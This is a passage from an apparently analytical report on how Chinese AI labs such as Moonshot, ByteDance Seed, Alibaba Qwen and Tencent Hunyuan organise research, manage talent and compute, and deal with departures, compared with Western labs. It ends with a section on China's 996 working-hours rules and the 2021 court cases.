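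Zeng Aohan, who was born after 2000 and hadn't finished a doctorate, wanted to focus on coding. Zheng Qinkai, who had long led Zhipu's coding models, agreed. Hou Zhenyu and others wanted to pursue the kind of reasoning that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had popularized. Tang had the groups work on both.

In April 2025 Zhipu released a set of models with 32 billion parameters, one of them strengthened for software engineering. Internal tests and users' reactions won more people over, and the company gradually put more into coding. It released GLM-4.5 in July and launched a monthly subscription for programmers in September. By December the subscription was bringing in over 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year, according to the chief executive, Zhang Peng.

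Running both options is a good way to settle an argument when they can be tested on small models. It wouldn't have settled Moonshot's question about K3, because no lab of that size can afford to train a flagship twice, so the founder had to decide. The tech lead of another Chinese lab told LatePost that good people don't need managing, and that it's enough to hire people better than yourself and give them chips. That approach stops working when two of those people want the same chips.

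### Researchers and infrastructure engineers

Admirers of the Chinese labs often argue that these labs get ideas into models faster because researchers and infrastructure engineers work as one group. The Moonshot case shows how this could happen. The objection to Su's method reached the people who could redesign it while they were still working on it. If a training engineer had first seen the method as a finished proposal, the refusal might have led Moonshot to drop it, or the two sides might have exchanged documents for weeks.

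The engineers also raised considerations that researchers wouldn't have had. Yaoyu Wang, an infrastructure engineer at Moonshot, said the company's traffic was growing very fast, so the team wanted a final design that cost almost nothing to run. According to 许, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions three days after K3's release because it was short of computing power.

Wang described a joke that colleagues tell when they get stuck, in which the engineers and researchers each blame themselves. The engineers say that any mathematically sound design must be buildable, so if they can't build it, they have probably misunderstood something. The researchers reply that if the system can't run it, they probably haven't thought the algorithm through.

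In American labs, people supposedly compete for the title of researcher and look down on unglamorous engineering work. Lambert describes a version of this in Interconnects. He writes that American scientists do better when they speak up for their own work, and that the culture now offers fame to "leading AI scientists", which leads to direct conflict. He had heard that a lab may need to pay off a top researcher to stop complaints about an idea that didn't make the final model, though he doesn't vouch for the story.

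The evidence for a difference in status is weak. OpenAI and Anthropic both give researchers and engineers the title "member of technical staff", which blurs the distinction on paper. Both also pay infrastructure engineers extremely well, and neither treats an engineer who can keep a large training run going as a second-class employee. Moonshot also makes some distinction between the two roles. *Attention Residuals* has three joint first authors, all of whom worked on the algorithm, while Wang gave the engineers' account in an online post.

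Scarcity probably explains part of the close cooperation. Moonshot's engineers and researchers had to redesign the method together because the full version was impractical on the company's hardware. A lab with more chips and faster connections between them might have simply used the full version. According to the paper, better hardware will eventually make that version practical. Any good team might work this closely when it's short of compute, so the cooperation may not be a distinctively Chinese habit, and it could fade as Chinese labs get more chips.

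Nobody has compared how long labs in the two countries take to get from a first experiment to a flagship model. In one case, Moonshot reached the decision a month after the first experiment and released the model after about five months. That is impressively quick, but it is a single success, described by people who were proud of it.

### Flat teams in Western labs

Liang's 2024 description resembles an account of OpenAI that Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build its coding agent Codex, published after leaving in 2025. He described research there as extremely bottom-up. When he joined in 2024 and asked about the roadmap for the next quarter, he learned that there wasn't one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined whatever looked promising. Three or four rival prototypes of Codex were circulating before the company decided to launch one. French-Owen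 had enjoyed the job, so his account is friendly, but he had less reason than Liang to impress investors.

OpenAI grew from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in the year French-Owen worked there, making it far larger than DeepSeek or Moonshot. A small headcount therefore isn't strictly necessary for this way of working, though he also wrote that growing so fast broke nearly everything, including communication and reporting lines. Researchers who were free to start a project also weren't guaranteed the chips to finish it. Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman systems, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

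The strongest example on the other side is the rumoured collapse of Meta's Llama team, which Interconnects attributes to people trying to advance their careers inside a hierarchy. If that's true, hierarchy is at least as much to blame as American ambition, and Chinese companies with many layers of management should have similar trouble. Whether a lab is a small start-up or a large corporate unit may matter more than whether it is Chinese or American.

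### Power without titles

Jo Freeman, an American political scientist, argued in the early 1970s that groups without formal structure develop informal elites, which are harder to challenge because nobody admits they exist. She was writing about the women's movement, but her argument fits research labs quite well.

Su has informal standing. People in the industry call him "God Su", and many of his colleagues had read his technical blog for years before they worked with him. When he posts a promising result in a chat group, people respond. A new graduate with the same result might wait longer for help, although a 17-year-old contributed to the final design, which suggests Moonshot doesn't ignore young researchers. At Zhipu, many of the people Tang called in had worked with him since Tsinghua. LatePost reports that such researchers can influence the company's direction even if their titles don't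 match their responsibilities. Someone outside the circle would have trouble knowing whom to persuade.

Flat organizations also depend heavily on the person at the top, because they have so few middle managers. Luo Fuli's team at Xiaomi grew from fewer than 20 people in January 2025 to 50 or 60 by early summer, and most of its researchers had never trained a large model. The first model the team released had 7 billion parameters. Luo decided to train two much larger models at the same time, one with several hundred billion parameters and one with a trillion. An engineer elsewhere said it would have been natural to finish the smaller one first and look at the results. Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder, heard a report roughly every two weeks but seldom interfered with technical decisions. Xiaomi gave the team great freedom, but that doesn't mean its members decided what to train.

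Founders can misjudge things, and so may a consensus built around a founder. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, said in June 2026 that he had asked Liang about two years earlier whether DeepSeek would go into AI coding, and that Liang had said no. Yan recalled that they thought China had too few programmers to make a big market. DeepSeek had already released models specialised in code, so Yan presumably meant products for programmers. By May 2026 Liang was telling investors that coding agents were the most important thing at that stage. Zhipu, whose founder let a doctoral student pursue a minority view for a few months, turned to coding earlier.

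Losing people is a particular danger for a company that works like this. DeepSeek has never written its vision down, and Liang says each employee may understand it a little differently. Knowledge of how to choose projects must be held largely by the people who have done it. Liang told the investors that keeping the team stable was the one thing he couldn't compromise on, and that if he managed it he would certainly achieve AGI. He also said the June funding round had greatly reduced the risk of losing people.

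His plan to have stricter departments around a loose research group creates a more immediate problem. The hierarchy makes sense because a service with millions of users needs people who are responsible for keeping it running. But the work on Attention Residuals happened almost entirely where research overlaps with those duties. A 17-year-old and a recent doctoral student could redesign the method quickly because the engineers who trained and served Moonshot's models were willing to argue with them late into a weekend night. If DeepSeek's engineers get managers, targets and a queue of requests while its researchers keep their freedom, the researchers can still start whatever they like, but they may wait longer to learn that an idea won't run.

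## Research teams inside large companies: ByteDance Seed, Alibaba Qwen and Tencent Hunyuan

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent grew rich on apps, shopping or games long before they trained language models, and they have had managers, targets and queues of requests for years. According to the LatePost article that Zhou translated, managers in Chinese internet companies normally gained power by launching a product, winning a market and bringing in revenue. A research team inside such a company gets a large budget and access to existing users, but the company can also split it, merge it or replace its leader.

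The parent companies' budgets let their teams work on a wider range of projects. In the job postings that Wu and colleagues collected, DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly wanted people to improve language models or build products on them. ByteDance and Alibaba also advertised for work on robots and wearable devices, and Alibaba's Qwen team wanted someone to build a voice assistant for car dashboards. Researchers at Seed and Qwen may not have to think much about sales, because the parent companies probably handle them.

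### How ByteDance built Seed

Before ChatGPT, ByteDance did its AI research in a unit called AI Lab. The company founded Seed in early 2023 to build large models, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. Around 2024 it separated model development from products, according to 钛媒体. Seed makes the models, a department called Flow makes Doubao and other apps, and the cloud business, Volcano Engine, sells to outside customers.

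By December 2024, Seed's staff believed they had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o, at least by their own standard. DeepSeek then showed them that their model wasn't good enough, and the whole department turned to reinforcement learning. This account comes from Into Asia's podcast interview *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* with Zhang Chi, a researcher who joined Seed in early 2025.

ByteDance also changed Seed's leadership. It hired Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google. Osawa and Victor, in *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies*, describe him as one of the key researchers in charge of the Gemini models. Wu reported to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, rather than to Zhu Wenjia, who already ran Seed. Several of Zhu's team leaders moved over to Wu. For some months Wu ran basic research and Zhu ran model applications. ByteDance folded AI Lab into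 Seed, and in October 2025 Zhu also began reporting to Wu.

Liang Rubo had told staff that ByteDance had missed opportunities in AI. The company became famous for measuring its users well, but one of the goals for 2025, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head*, was to push the limits of "intelligence" instead of chasing product figures such as Doubao's daily users.

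In August 2026 Seed reorganized again and created four departments, as TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) reported. A machine-translated notice on Webull has more detail on what each does:

- Pretrain Data brings together data teams that had worked separately on text, code, images and speech.
- Horizon RL combines several post-training groups and tries to raise the ceiling of the model's basic ability.
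- Product Posttrain-Work adapts models for office tasks and business customers.
- Product Posttrain-Chat, which is Zhu's old application team under a new name, does the same for consumer conversation.

All four heads report to Wu. Separate people now handle product requests and work on the model's underlying ability, apparently to keep the requests from taking over. Wu will have to choose between the two kinds of work when chips run short. Seed may need a lot of chips soon, because ByteDance has discussed a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, though that plan is at an early stage.

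ByteDance reorganized its safety work at about the same time. In August it reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety, alongside Seed, Flow and the video app Douyin, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). In October Seed created its own Alignment & Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers worldwide, as AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported.

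### Seed Edge and the ordinary review

The clearest attempt to protect long-term research is Seed Edge, which ByteDance launched in January 2025. The company had previously tried to develop models quickly with few resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seed Edge for AI innovation aiming for AGI* (2025). ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had been talking to experts personally and encouraging work on basic questions.

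On its recruiting page for the Seed Edge programme, ByteDance Seed promises small, flat groups in which researchers can easily propose new topics. ByteDance judges their work over longer periods, without half-yearly reviews or OKRs (objectives and key results, a system of goals against which staff report progress). It also assigns computing power to each research project.

The promise of chips may matter most, since researchers can do little with free time without them. But Seed Edge's approach differs from DeepSeek's, which Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 let anyone use the cluster without approval. If Seed Edge hands out chips by project, somebody has to decide what counts as a project. Seed Edge's published work so far includes a test of how well agents learn from the environment they act in, and a study of models that pass information through the same layers repeatedly.

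Everyone else at ByteDance has performance reviews. Feng reports in *ByteDance raises annual bonus for high-performing employees amid restructuring* that most staff could receive one of eight grades in 2024. The fifth highest, M for "meet expectations", usually brought a bonus of three months' salary. That year the company added 5% to 15% to the bonuses of everyone with an M or better, mostly in share options. For someone with an M, this meant five days' to two weeks' extra pay.

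In December 2025 ByteDance told staff that it would raise the year's total bonus spending by 35% and its spending on salary increases by 150% (Lv, 2025, *ByteDance Lifts 2025 Bonus Pool by 35%*). These figures cover the whole company, and AI specialists are in a different market. Recruiters quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) put the package of a core Seed specialist with three to five years' experience at 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) or more a year, in cash and equity, though recruiters have some interest in high numbers.

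The most quoted pay figure is for Guo Daya, who left DeepSeek in 2026. LatePost reported that Guo's total pay at Seed could average 100 million yuan a year, depending on the valuation of stock options, according to *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026). A vice president of Douyin Group denied the rumour the same day, saying that everyone who joins Seed gets cash plus options in ByteDance and in Doubao that vest over four years, with no special conditions (Yicai Global, 2026). The vice president didn't say how much Guo would be paid, and standard options could still be worth a very large amount if ByteDance granted enough of them.

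The Doubao options are a way to keep people whom rivals are trying to hire, and they also tie researchers' wealth to the chatbot's success. If the standard package applies throughout Seed, as the vice president said, even people in Seed Edge, who are free from half-yearly reviews, have a financial reason to care how Doubao does.

### Top Seed

Seed recruits its most promising young researchers through Top Seed, which offers permanent jobs to new PhD graduates and internships to current students. ByteDance Seed's *Top Seed Talent Program* limits the permanent jobs to doctoral candidates graduating between September 2025 and August 2026. Applicants need deep expertise in one area of AI, plus influential papers or a significant contribution to open-source software. ByteDance says it values potential as much as past achievements, but it also calls past achievements necessary. Like some other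 Chinese labs, Seed asks for a research record but not work experience.

Interns can choose their own topics, work remotely, collaborate with a university and publish. They get the same access and resources as permanent staff. Yicai Global's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Boosts Campus Hiring by 25%* reports pay of 2,000 yuan ($278) a day, or up to 40,000 yuan in a month of 20 working days. That is nearly three-fifths of the average 68,051 yuan a month offered to engineers working on language-model algorithms, the best-paid common technical job. ByteDance Seed says top interns and some new graduates can join an extra incentive scheme.

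ByteDance's advertisement mentions only successful work by interns, but some of it is substantial. One intern led the development of HybridFlow, a widely used open-source system for reinforcement learning. Another was joint first author of COMET, a technique for training models that use only some of their parameters for each token. ByteDance says COMET has saved it millions of hours of chip time. A third stayed for three years and published work on learning from video at a leading computer vision conference.

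The list of topics shows how Seed separates research from the rest of the company. Top Seed covers language models, speech, robotics and science. ByteDance directs doctoral students interested in search, advertising, hardware or AI safety to another programme, Soaring Star. The Chinese word for safety also means security, and ByteDance may mean mostly security here. Still, it advertised safety alongside product work, at least until Seed formed its alignment team.

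### Zhang Chi's year in the maths team

Zhang Chi earned a doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, and worked at a research institute in Beijing before joining Seed. Zhang's job there was to help build a model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. Zhang thought the project was mostly for publicity, because such a model would be "a perfect thing to brag about".

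The daily routine sounds relaxed. Team members arrived at 10:30 or 11 in the morning and left around 9 or 9:30 at night. Nobody arranged meetings between noon and two, so people could sleep or go for a walk. The company provided a free dinner, and a free ride home after 9:30. Zhang counted about nine hours of work, including a dinner of an hour or more, which leaves roughly eight hours of work over an eleven-hour day. There was one group meeting a week, and people arranged any others themselves.

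The pressure came from benchmarks, the standard tests on which labs compare their models. Each team leader was responsible for particular benchmarks, Zhang said, and a team that fell too far behind on them could expect a worse evaluation. Nobody shouted about beating OpenAI, but people knew what would count and concentrated on the tests, a habit researchers call benchmaxxing. Zhang thought this led Seed to produce models that did well on benchmarks but worse in real use. Friends at other Chinese companies described the same thing, though Zhang had no direct experience of those companies.

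Reviews encourage this even when managers are sensible, because a leader can easily show a committee a score but can't easily show that a model has become more useful. Zhang said that labs should keep private tests to learn how good their models really are. But a leader can't compare private results with Google's, so they can't replace public scores in a review.

In the summer of 2025 the team reached silver-medal level, while Google's Gemini took gold. After that the maths team gradually took on responsibility for the maths performance of Seed's main models, and the work stopped feeling like research. Zhang found it "a little boring". The team had started with one distant goal, which is close to what Seed Edge promises, but it sat in the ordinary language-model division, whose staff had OKRs or KPIs to meet. Once the contest was over, there was no obvious reason to keep the team separate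 from product delivery.

According to Zhang, the fastest chips went to pretraining and post-training, while other teams used the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China under American export rules. Seed also had Chinese chips, but teams in a hurry avoided training on them because they were hard to use fully. Zhang estimated that a full round of training, from pretraining to finished model, took ByteDance about half a year. Google was rumoured to need three months. Zhang, a former Google intern, also remembered Google's internal software as much smoother to work with.

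By the end, most of the remaining work was cleaning data. The post-training software already existed, and the main way to improve a model was to feed it better examples. Zhang said many Chinese companies take a shortcut through distillation, copying answers from Claude, Gemini or GPT into their own training data. Zhang added that "we" had spent too much time on it, without making clear whether this meant ByteDance or Chinese labs in general. Lambert, on Interconnects, believed Chinese researchers accept data work more readily than Americans do. Zhang accepted it for about a year, then left for a post at Peking University to look for cheaper ways of running models. Zhang argued that a method that improved efficiency by even 5% could save a company a lot, but that companies prefer to add chips and will try to hire the inventor once the idea works.

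This is one person's account, and the maths team was unusual. Zhang said that the pretraining and post-training teams worked under completely different pressure, because they had to fix problems in models that the public was using. Zhang also had a new laboratory to promote and a reason to argue that universities were better for research. But the podcast was long, and most of what Zhang described didn't make anyone in particular look bad, so the details of daily life are fairly believable.

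### Who left Seed

The business site Jiemian counted nearly 70 technical specialists who had left Seed within a year, about 30 of them for Tencent. KrASIA's *ByteDance's Seed team loses 70 staff* summarised the figure in April 2026, 钛媒体 cited it in July, and ChinaTechNews repeated it in December from another Chinese outlet, Tech Planet. The later reports all give the same count, so they don't confirm it, and the year it covers had ended by the spring. It is also hard to work out a turnover rate without knowing how many people Seed employed.

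The seniority of those who left matters more. GMT8 Press' *Tencent has recruited several key employees from ByteDance Seed* (2026) lists the heads of Seed's visual AI platform, training infrastructure and reinforcement learning algorithms, as well as an infrastructure engineer named Zhang Chi (not the mathematician on the podcast). All now report to Tencent's chief AI scientist. Feng Jiashi, who led Seed's basic research on vision, heads a multimodal team at Tencent. A smaller group went to Alibaba.

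Some people had left for American companies earlier. Qiao Siyuan joined from Google DeepMind in early 2025, soon after Wu, and had moved to Meta by that November, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance’s Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025). Jiang Lu, who led work on video generation, went to Apple. Investors have also backed more than 30 AI start-ups with ByteDance veterans among their founders. ByteDance has fought some departing employees over noncompete agreements, but people have still found ways to leave.

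Observers quoted in ChinaTechNews blame the departures on changes inside the large companies as well as offers from outside. The companies have cut the number of managers and moved small independent research teams into the main business, where they have to show a connection to revenue. Investors readily fund founders who have worked at a large company, and start-ups with a dozen engineers now match big-company cash and add equity and more freedom. Zhang Chi's reasons fit the explanation based on internal changes quite well. But the departing managers mostly took similar jobs at another giant, so they can't have left because they disliked big companies. Better pay or a higher position seems more likely.

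The same recruiters say that Moonshot and DeepSeek have kept their staff much better, and that core departures from DeepSeek were rare until one recent exit. They understate DeepSeek's losses, since four of its Key Team had left by mid-2026. Departures from big companies are also more visible, because these companies have more staff and reporters follow their organization charts.

### Qwen without Lin Junyang

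Alibaba's most prominent departure was that of Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Qwen, the family of open-weight models that made Alibaba well known among developers abroad. Lin resigned in the early hours of 4 March 2026 with a post on X, as Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) recounts: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." About 12 hours later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, addressed Qwen's staff at an emergency meeting, according to Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*.

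Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, left the same week as Lin, and the head of Qwen Code had joined Meta in January, as Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* reported. Lin had been covering the Qwen Code job and was still sharing recruitment posts for it a week before resigning. Lin's later start-up, Pragmatik Labs in Shanghai, builds AI agents.

The farewell post gave no reason, but it came shortly after a reorganization. Alibaba was dividing the model team, which left Lin in charge of much less, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). Executives admitted at an internal meeting that they had communicated the change badly. Lin had thought that pretraining, post-training and infrastructure should work more closely together, as Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures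 to Three* explains, and Qwen had been building its own infrastructure team since mid-2025. Moonshot's engineers and researchers worked together in this way on Attention Residuals. Moonshot's founder could choose to work that way, whereas Lin needed the agreement of people higher up.

Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* gives an insider's more personal explanation. Large Chinese internet companies often let several teams start on the same uncertain project at once, which they call horse racing. Alibaba had hired Zhou Hao, a senior researcher from Google DeepMind, who took over post-training and reported to Zhou Jingren, the head of Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, to which Qwen belonged. In the insider's view, this added another leader of equal rank and intensified the competition. The two explanations are compatible, since losing teams and gaining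 rivals could both lead someone to leave.

There were also at least the beginnings of a dispute about money. Developers around the world used Qwen because they could download it, but companies that run the model on their own machines don't buy access from Alibaba. CnTechPost reports that Alibaba was trying to work out how much its open releases cost it in sales. In an email on 5 March, Eddie Wu assured staff that the open-source strategy would continue. He also confirmed that Zhou Jingren would go on leading the lab (Li, 2026, *Alibaba committed to AI advancement amid leadership shake up*), and announced a new group to coordinate support for foundation models.

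The arrangement lasted about three months. 钛媒体 traces the changes:

| 2026 | What Alibaba changed |
|---|---|
| March | It put Tongyi Lab, the Qwen app, its model-selling business and other AI units into Alibaba Token Hub, directly under Eddie Wu |
| April | It turned Tongyi Lab into a business division and set up a group technology committee |
| June | It merged that division with another lab to form Token Foundry, again under Eddie Wu, and made Zhou Jingren chief scientist with a new research institute to run |

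Alibaba's slogan for Token Hub was to create, deliver and apply tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. A team that had set out to make models developers admired was now part of a business that stretched from data centres to paying customers. Zhou's new post might be a promotion or a polite removal. 钛媒体 sees it as a division of labour in which some people explore what models can do and others turn that work into products, similar to what ByteDance attempted with Seed Edge.

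Alibaba took control because somebody had to choose among its teams' goals. Its cloud staff wanted to sell computing, its model team wanted capability and influence, its app team wanted users, and its shopping division wanted purchases. The choice mattered more because the company was planning to spend at least 380 billion yuan (over $50 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Qwen's researchers had considerable freedom while Alibaba could treat their models as a technical project, but when the models became central to the business, the chief executive wanted to run them personally. Lin's reputation abroad did not prevent this, though it presumably made founding a company easier.

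### Yao Shunyu at Tencent

Tencent gave a researcher more power while Alibaba was doing the opposite. Tencent's Hunyuan models had begun as a joint effort of several departments, including a research lab and the teams responsible for machine learning software and big data. Different groups supplied the data, algorithms and chips. According to 钛媒体, this made it hard to hold any one person responsible when the model turned out badly.

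In late 2025 Tencent hired Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨), an OpenAI researcher known for ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and taking actions. English-language reports sometimes confuse him with another AI researcher, 姚顺宇, whose name has a different last character but is spelled the same in Latin letters. The other Yao trained as a physicist and worked at Anthropic before moving to Google DeepMind in 2025.

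Tencent's Yao became chief AI scientist in the office of the chief executive and president, and took charge of the AI infrastructure and language model departments. In March 2026 Tencent closed its ten-year-old AI Lab and moved some of the staff to Hunyuan. On 23 July it merged the language model department with the one for multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, and put Yao in charge of the combined department. Yao was 28 when the LatePost article appeared, and had sat next to Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, when the provincial party secretary inspected the company.

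Yao hadn't launched a successful product for Tencent when this began. But the company needed someone responsible for the whole model, and the people who had succeeded in games or messaging didn't know how to train one. Controlling hiring also helped him, since the engineers from Seed came to work for him directly and owed nothing to Hunyuan's older managers. Some recruits seem to have joined out of ambition alone. One told LatePost they believed "Brother Yao" would eventually make Hunyuan number one. Yao reportedly made reaching number one a condition for publishing technical reports.

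Tencent said in May that use of the new Hunyuan model inside the company was about ten times that of the previous version and that 131 of its products had adopted it. These figures are weaker evidence of success than they seem, because a company can encourage its product teams to use its own model.

The team behind WeChat, Tencent's most important product, trains a separate model, WeLM, for an assistant it has been testing, and sends some difficult questions to DeepSeek. This makes economic sense because WeChat has a billion users and will find it hard to charge them for an assistant, so every question they ask costs Tencent money. A cheap model specialized for WeChat may suit it better than Yao's most capable one. Yao therefore has authority over the company's main research effort but not over whether its largest service uses the results.

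Concentrating power also led to departures. ChinaTechNews reported that Pang Tianyu, Hunyuan's chief research scientist, resigned in November, less than nine months after joining, and that Bo Liefeng, who had led the multimodal department before the merger, was also leaving. It's hard to see what Bo could have done at Tencent once Yao had the job, and any merger will probably leave someone in that position.

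### Luo Fuli at Xiaomi

Xiaomi, which earns its money from phones and cars, had no large, established AI organization to rearrange, so Luo Fuli, who was 31 in the autumn of 2026, built a new group without taking over anyone's department. Like Yao, she had authority before her team had earned anything, but Xiaomi's founder mostly kept out of technical decisions, and few other units at the company could claim the same chips.

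At some of the companies LatePost studied, researchers could get compute even for ideas that the person in charge expected to fail. This freedom may not last, because a parent company may tolerate it in a team of 50 but not in one of 500. Luo's training runs are expensive, and someone at Xiaomi will eventually ask how they help the company sell phones and cars.

### Meta's Llama group

The best-known Western case of a model team struggling inside a large company is Meta's Llama group. Lambert passed on a rumour about its collapse in Interconnects, but other accounts come from named sources. Tijmen Blankevoort, who had worked on Llama, wrote in an essay on leaving in July 2025 that a culture of fear had spread through Meta's AI organization and that many people there didn't know its mission. Blankevoort attributed much of the fear to constant reviews and layoffs.

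Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama team had used different versions of Llama 4 on different benchmarks to get better results. He said Mark Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was well placed to know, but he didn't run the Llama team, and he had a stake in the matter because he was leaving to found a company. Public records support part of his account. In April 2025 Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 to a popular chatbot ranking, and the ranking's operators complained publicly.

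This closely resembles Zhang's description of Seed. In both companies the benchmark score mattered to people's careers, so they worked on the score. But the companies then acted differently. Meta put its AI work under Alexandr Wang, the founder of a data-labelling company, in June 2025, divided the organization into four groups that August, and cut about 600 AI jobs in October. Wang was 28 at the time, which makes Tencent's choice of Yao look less unusual. Unlike Yao, Wang had built a successful business, but he hadn't led the training of a frontier model.

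### Size or country

Most of these teams' problems also occur in Western companies. In 2023, after ChatGPT caught it unprepared, Google merged its two rival AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, for much the same reason that Tencent broke up its AI Lab. Google and Alibaba both wanted to turn models into products faster, but Google moved the Gemini app team into DeepMind in 2024, while Alibaba moved its lab into a business group. Chinese companies call competition between internal teams a "horse race", and Tencent still uses it deliberately. Google Brain and DeepMind also competed for years, though Google had no name for the practice.

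Researchers change companies in both China and the US, for example from Seed to Tencent or from Google to OpenAI. Researchers told Lambert that competition for staff in Beijing was very similar to that in the US, and that changing jobs was normal.

Reviews also depend heavily on company size. DeepSeek can do without numerical targets partly because its founder can know, or know of, most of the researchers, while ByteDance had about 110,000 employees in 2024 and needed some way to compare them. A company can exempt a favoured group, and Google has also had protected research groups. The maths team's history suggests that the exemption has to be in writing, because managers with a model to ship will always want help from good researchers nearby.

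Company size is a weaker explanation for the differences in chips. All large labs ration compute, and OpenAI's safety researchers complained about their share. At Seed, though, rationing also determines which kind of chip a team gets, because of export controls rather than Chinese management. A team outside the main effort gets hardware that an equivalent group at Google would never have to use. This puts teams far from the flagship model at a greater disadvantage and gives researchers another reason to join the product work even when nobody orders them to.

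The dispute over Qwen's open releases also had local causes. Alibaba was giving away models that its cloud division was trying to sell, in a country where businesses have been slow to pay for software. Meta gave Llama away too, but it funded the work with advertising and sold little access to its models. An American cloud company with a popular open model might have had the same dispute, but none of the leading ones had committed to open weights to the same extent when Lin resigned.

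## Working hours: the 996 schedule in China and abroad

Outsiders often assume that Chinese AI labs work a schedule known as 996, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. That reputation comes from the labs' parent companies and older rivals. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek's Secret to Success*, the schedule emerged in the mid-2000s as China's internet industry grew, and so did clocking in and out, weekly or even daily reports, and ranking employees against each other.

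Companies were often vague about whether 996 was compulsory. The classified advertising site 58.com openly adopted it in 2016 but, after criticism, said it merely encouraged the schedule. A slide that spread on Chinese social media in early 2019 listed one company's usual hours as 9:30 a.m. to 9 p.m., with a 6 p.m. finish on Wednesdays for "family day" and six-day weeks for urgent projects. That year the online retailer JD.com said overtime wasn't compulsory, while its founder said everyone must want to push themselves to the limit.

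In March 2019 programmers started a protest page on GitHub. They called it 996.ICU because they thought people who worked 996 would end up in intensive care. They collected evidence against particular companies and advised readers to "go home at 6 pm without feeling sorry". Within two weeks more than 200,000 users had bookmarked the page. Several Chinese browsers, including Tencent's and Alibaba's, blocked it.

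Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, called 996 a great blessing. The organizers of the campaign against it insisted they weren't a political movement and only wanted employers to obey labour law. Quartz linked this caution to the fate of recent activism over factory workers' rights. The state-run People's Daily partly agreed with the organizers, questioning whether 996 was legitimate and writing that individuals found it almost impossible to refuse.

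### What the law allows

Chinese law already limited working hours when the protests began. The *Labor Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 1994) allows at most eight hours a day and an average of 44 hours a week, and requires at least one day off a week. The State Council (1995), China's cabinet, then set the standard week at 40 hours. Employers can add overtime after consulting the union and the workers, normally up to one hour a day, or up to three for special reasons, with a limit of 36 hours a month.

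A 996 schedule keeps someone at work for 72 hours a week. If meals and rest take two hours a day, 60 hours of work remain, which is 20 more than the standard week. An average month has 52/12 weeks, so the monthly overtime is

$$\big(6 \times (12 - 2) - 40\big) \times \frac{52}{12} \approx 87 \text{ hours}$$

This overtime is about 2.4 times the legal limit of 36 hours a month, which allows a working week of about 48 hours. A 996 worker would need nearly four hours of breaks every working day to stay within the limit.

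The pay rules also make 996 expensive for employers who follow them. Overtime on a working day costs at least 150% of normal wages, and work on a rest day costs at least 200% unless the employee gets another day off instead. With the same two-hour breaks, a 996 worker does ten hours of weekday overtime and ten hours of rest-day work a week, which adds 35 hours' normal pay to the standard 40. The employer would pay about 88% more for 50% more work.

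Some staff fall outside these rules because companies can register them under a flexible or comprehensive working hours system, which changes when they are owed overtime (Simmons & Simmons, *Working time in the People's Republic of China*, 2018). The number of AI researchers working under these systems isn't publicly known.

### The August 2021 cases

On 26 August 2021 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security and the Supreme People's Court jointly published accounts of ten labour disputes. Bloomberg's *China’s Top Court Says Excessive ‘996’ Work Culture Is Illegal* (2021) called the publication China's most detailed warning yet against overwork. The court and the ministry were applying existing law. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The 996 typical cases* (2021) explains that the accounts were edited summaries that lower courts and arbitrators should consult but aren't bound by.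 The ministry seems to have initiated the publication, and its aim was to make overtime decisions more consistent.

In the most quoted case, a courier company had 996 in its rules and dismissed a new employee who refused to work it. An arbitration commission ordered the company to pay 8,000 yuan (about $1,200), one month's salary. Human Resources Online's *10 illegal labour practices in China and how the court ruled* summarises the other cases. One technology firm had made an employee sign away overtime pay, and an arbitration commission ordered it to pay 24,000 yuan anyway. An online company counted overtime only after 9 p.m., saying its staff spent 6 to 9 p.m. eating and resting. A court found three hours far too long for dinner and awarded the employee 32,000 yuan.

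The last case is the most relevant to research labs, where people may be in the building for eleven hours without working the whole time. The court rejected the fictional dinner break but accepted that a company can require employees to apply for overtime. A researcher who stays late without asking anyone therefore has a weaker claim than one whose manager ordered the extra hours.

In *The end of '996'?*, McGregor (2021) explained that Chinese tech workers had a clearer claim to unpaid overtime wages, which was more cautious than the article's initial announcement that they could have their nights and weekends back. Employees still had to bring that claim, and in at least eight of the ten cases they had already left or lost the job. Zhao Hongmei, a law professor in Beijing, argues that the working-time rules are hard to enforce and fit badly with the rules on wages and social insurance, which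 gives employers an incentive to evade them. An engineer who hopes to stay at a lab and receive its shares has little reason to go to arbitration.

### Liang's case against overtime

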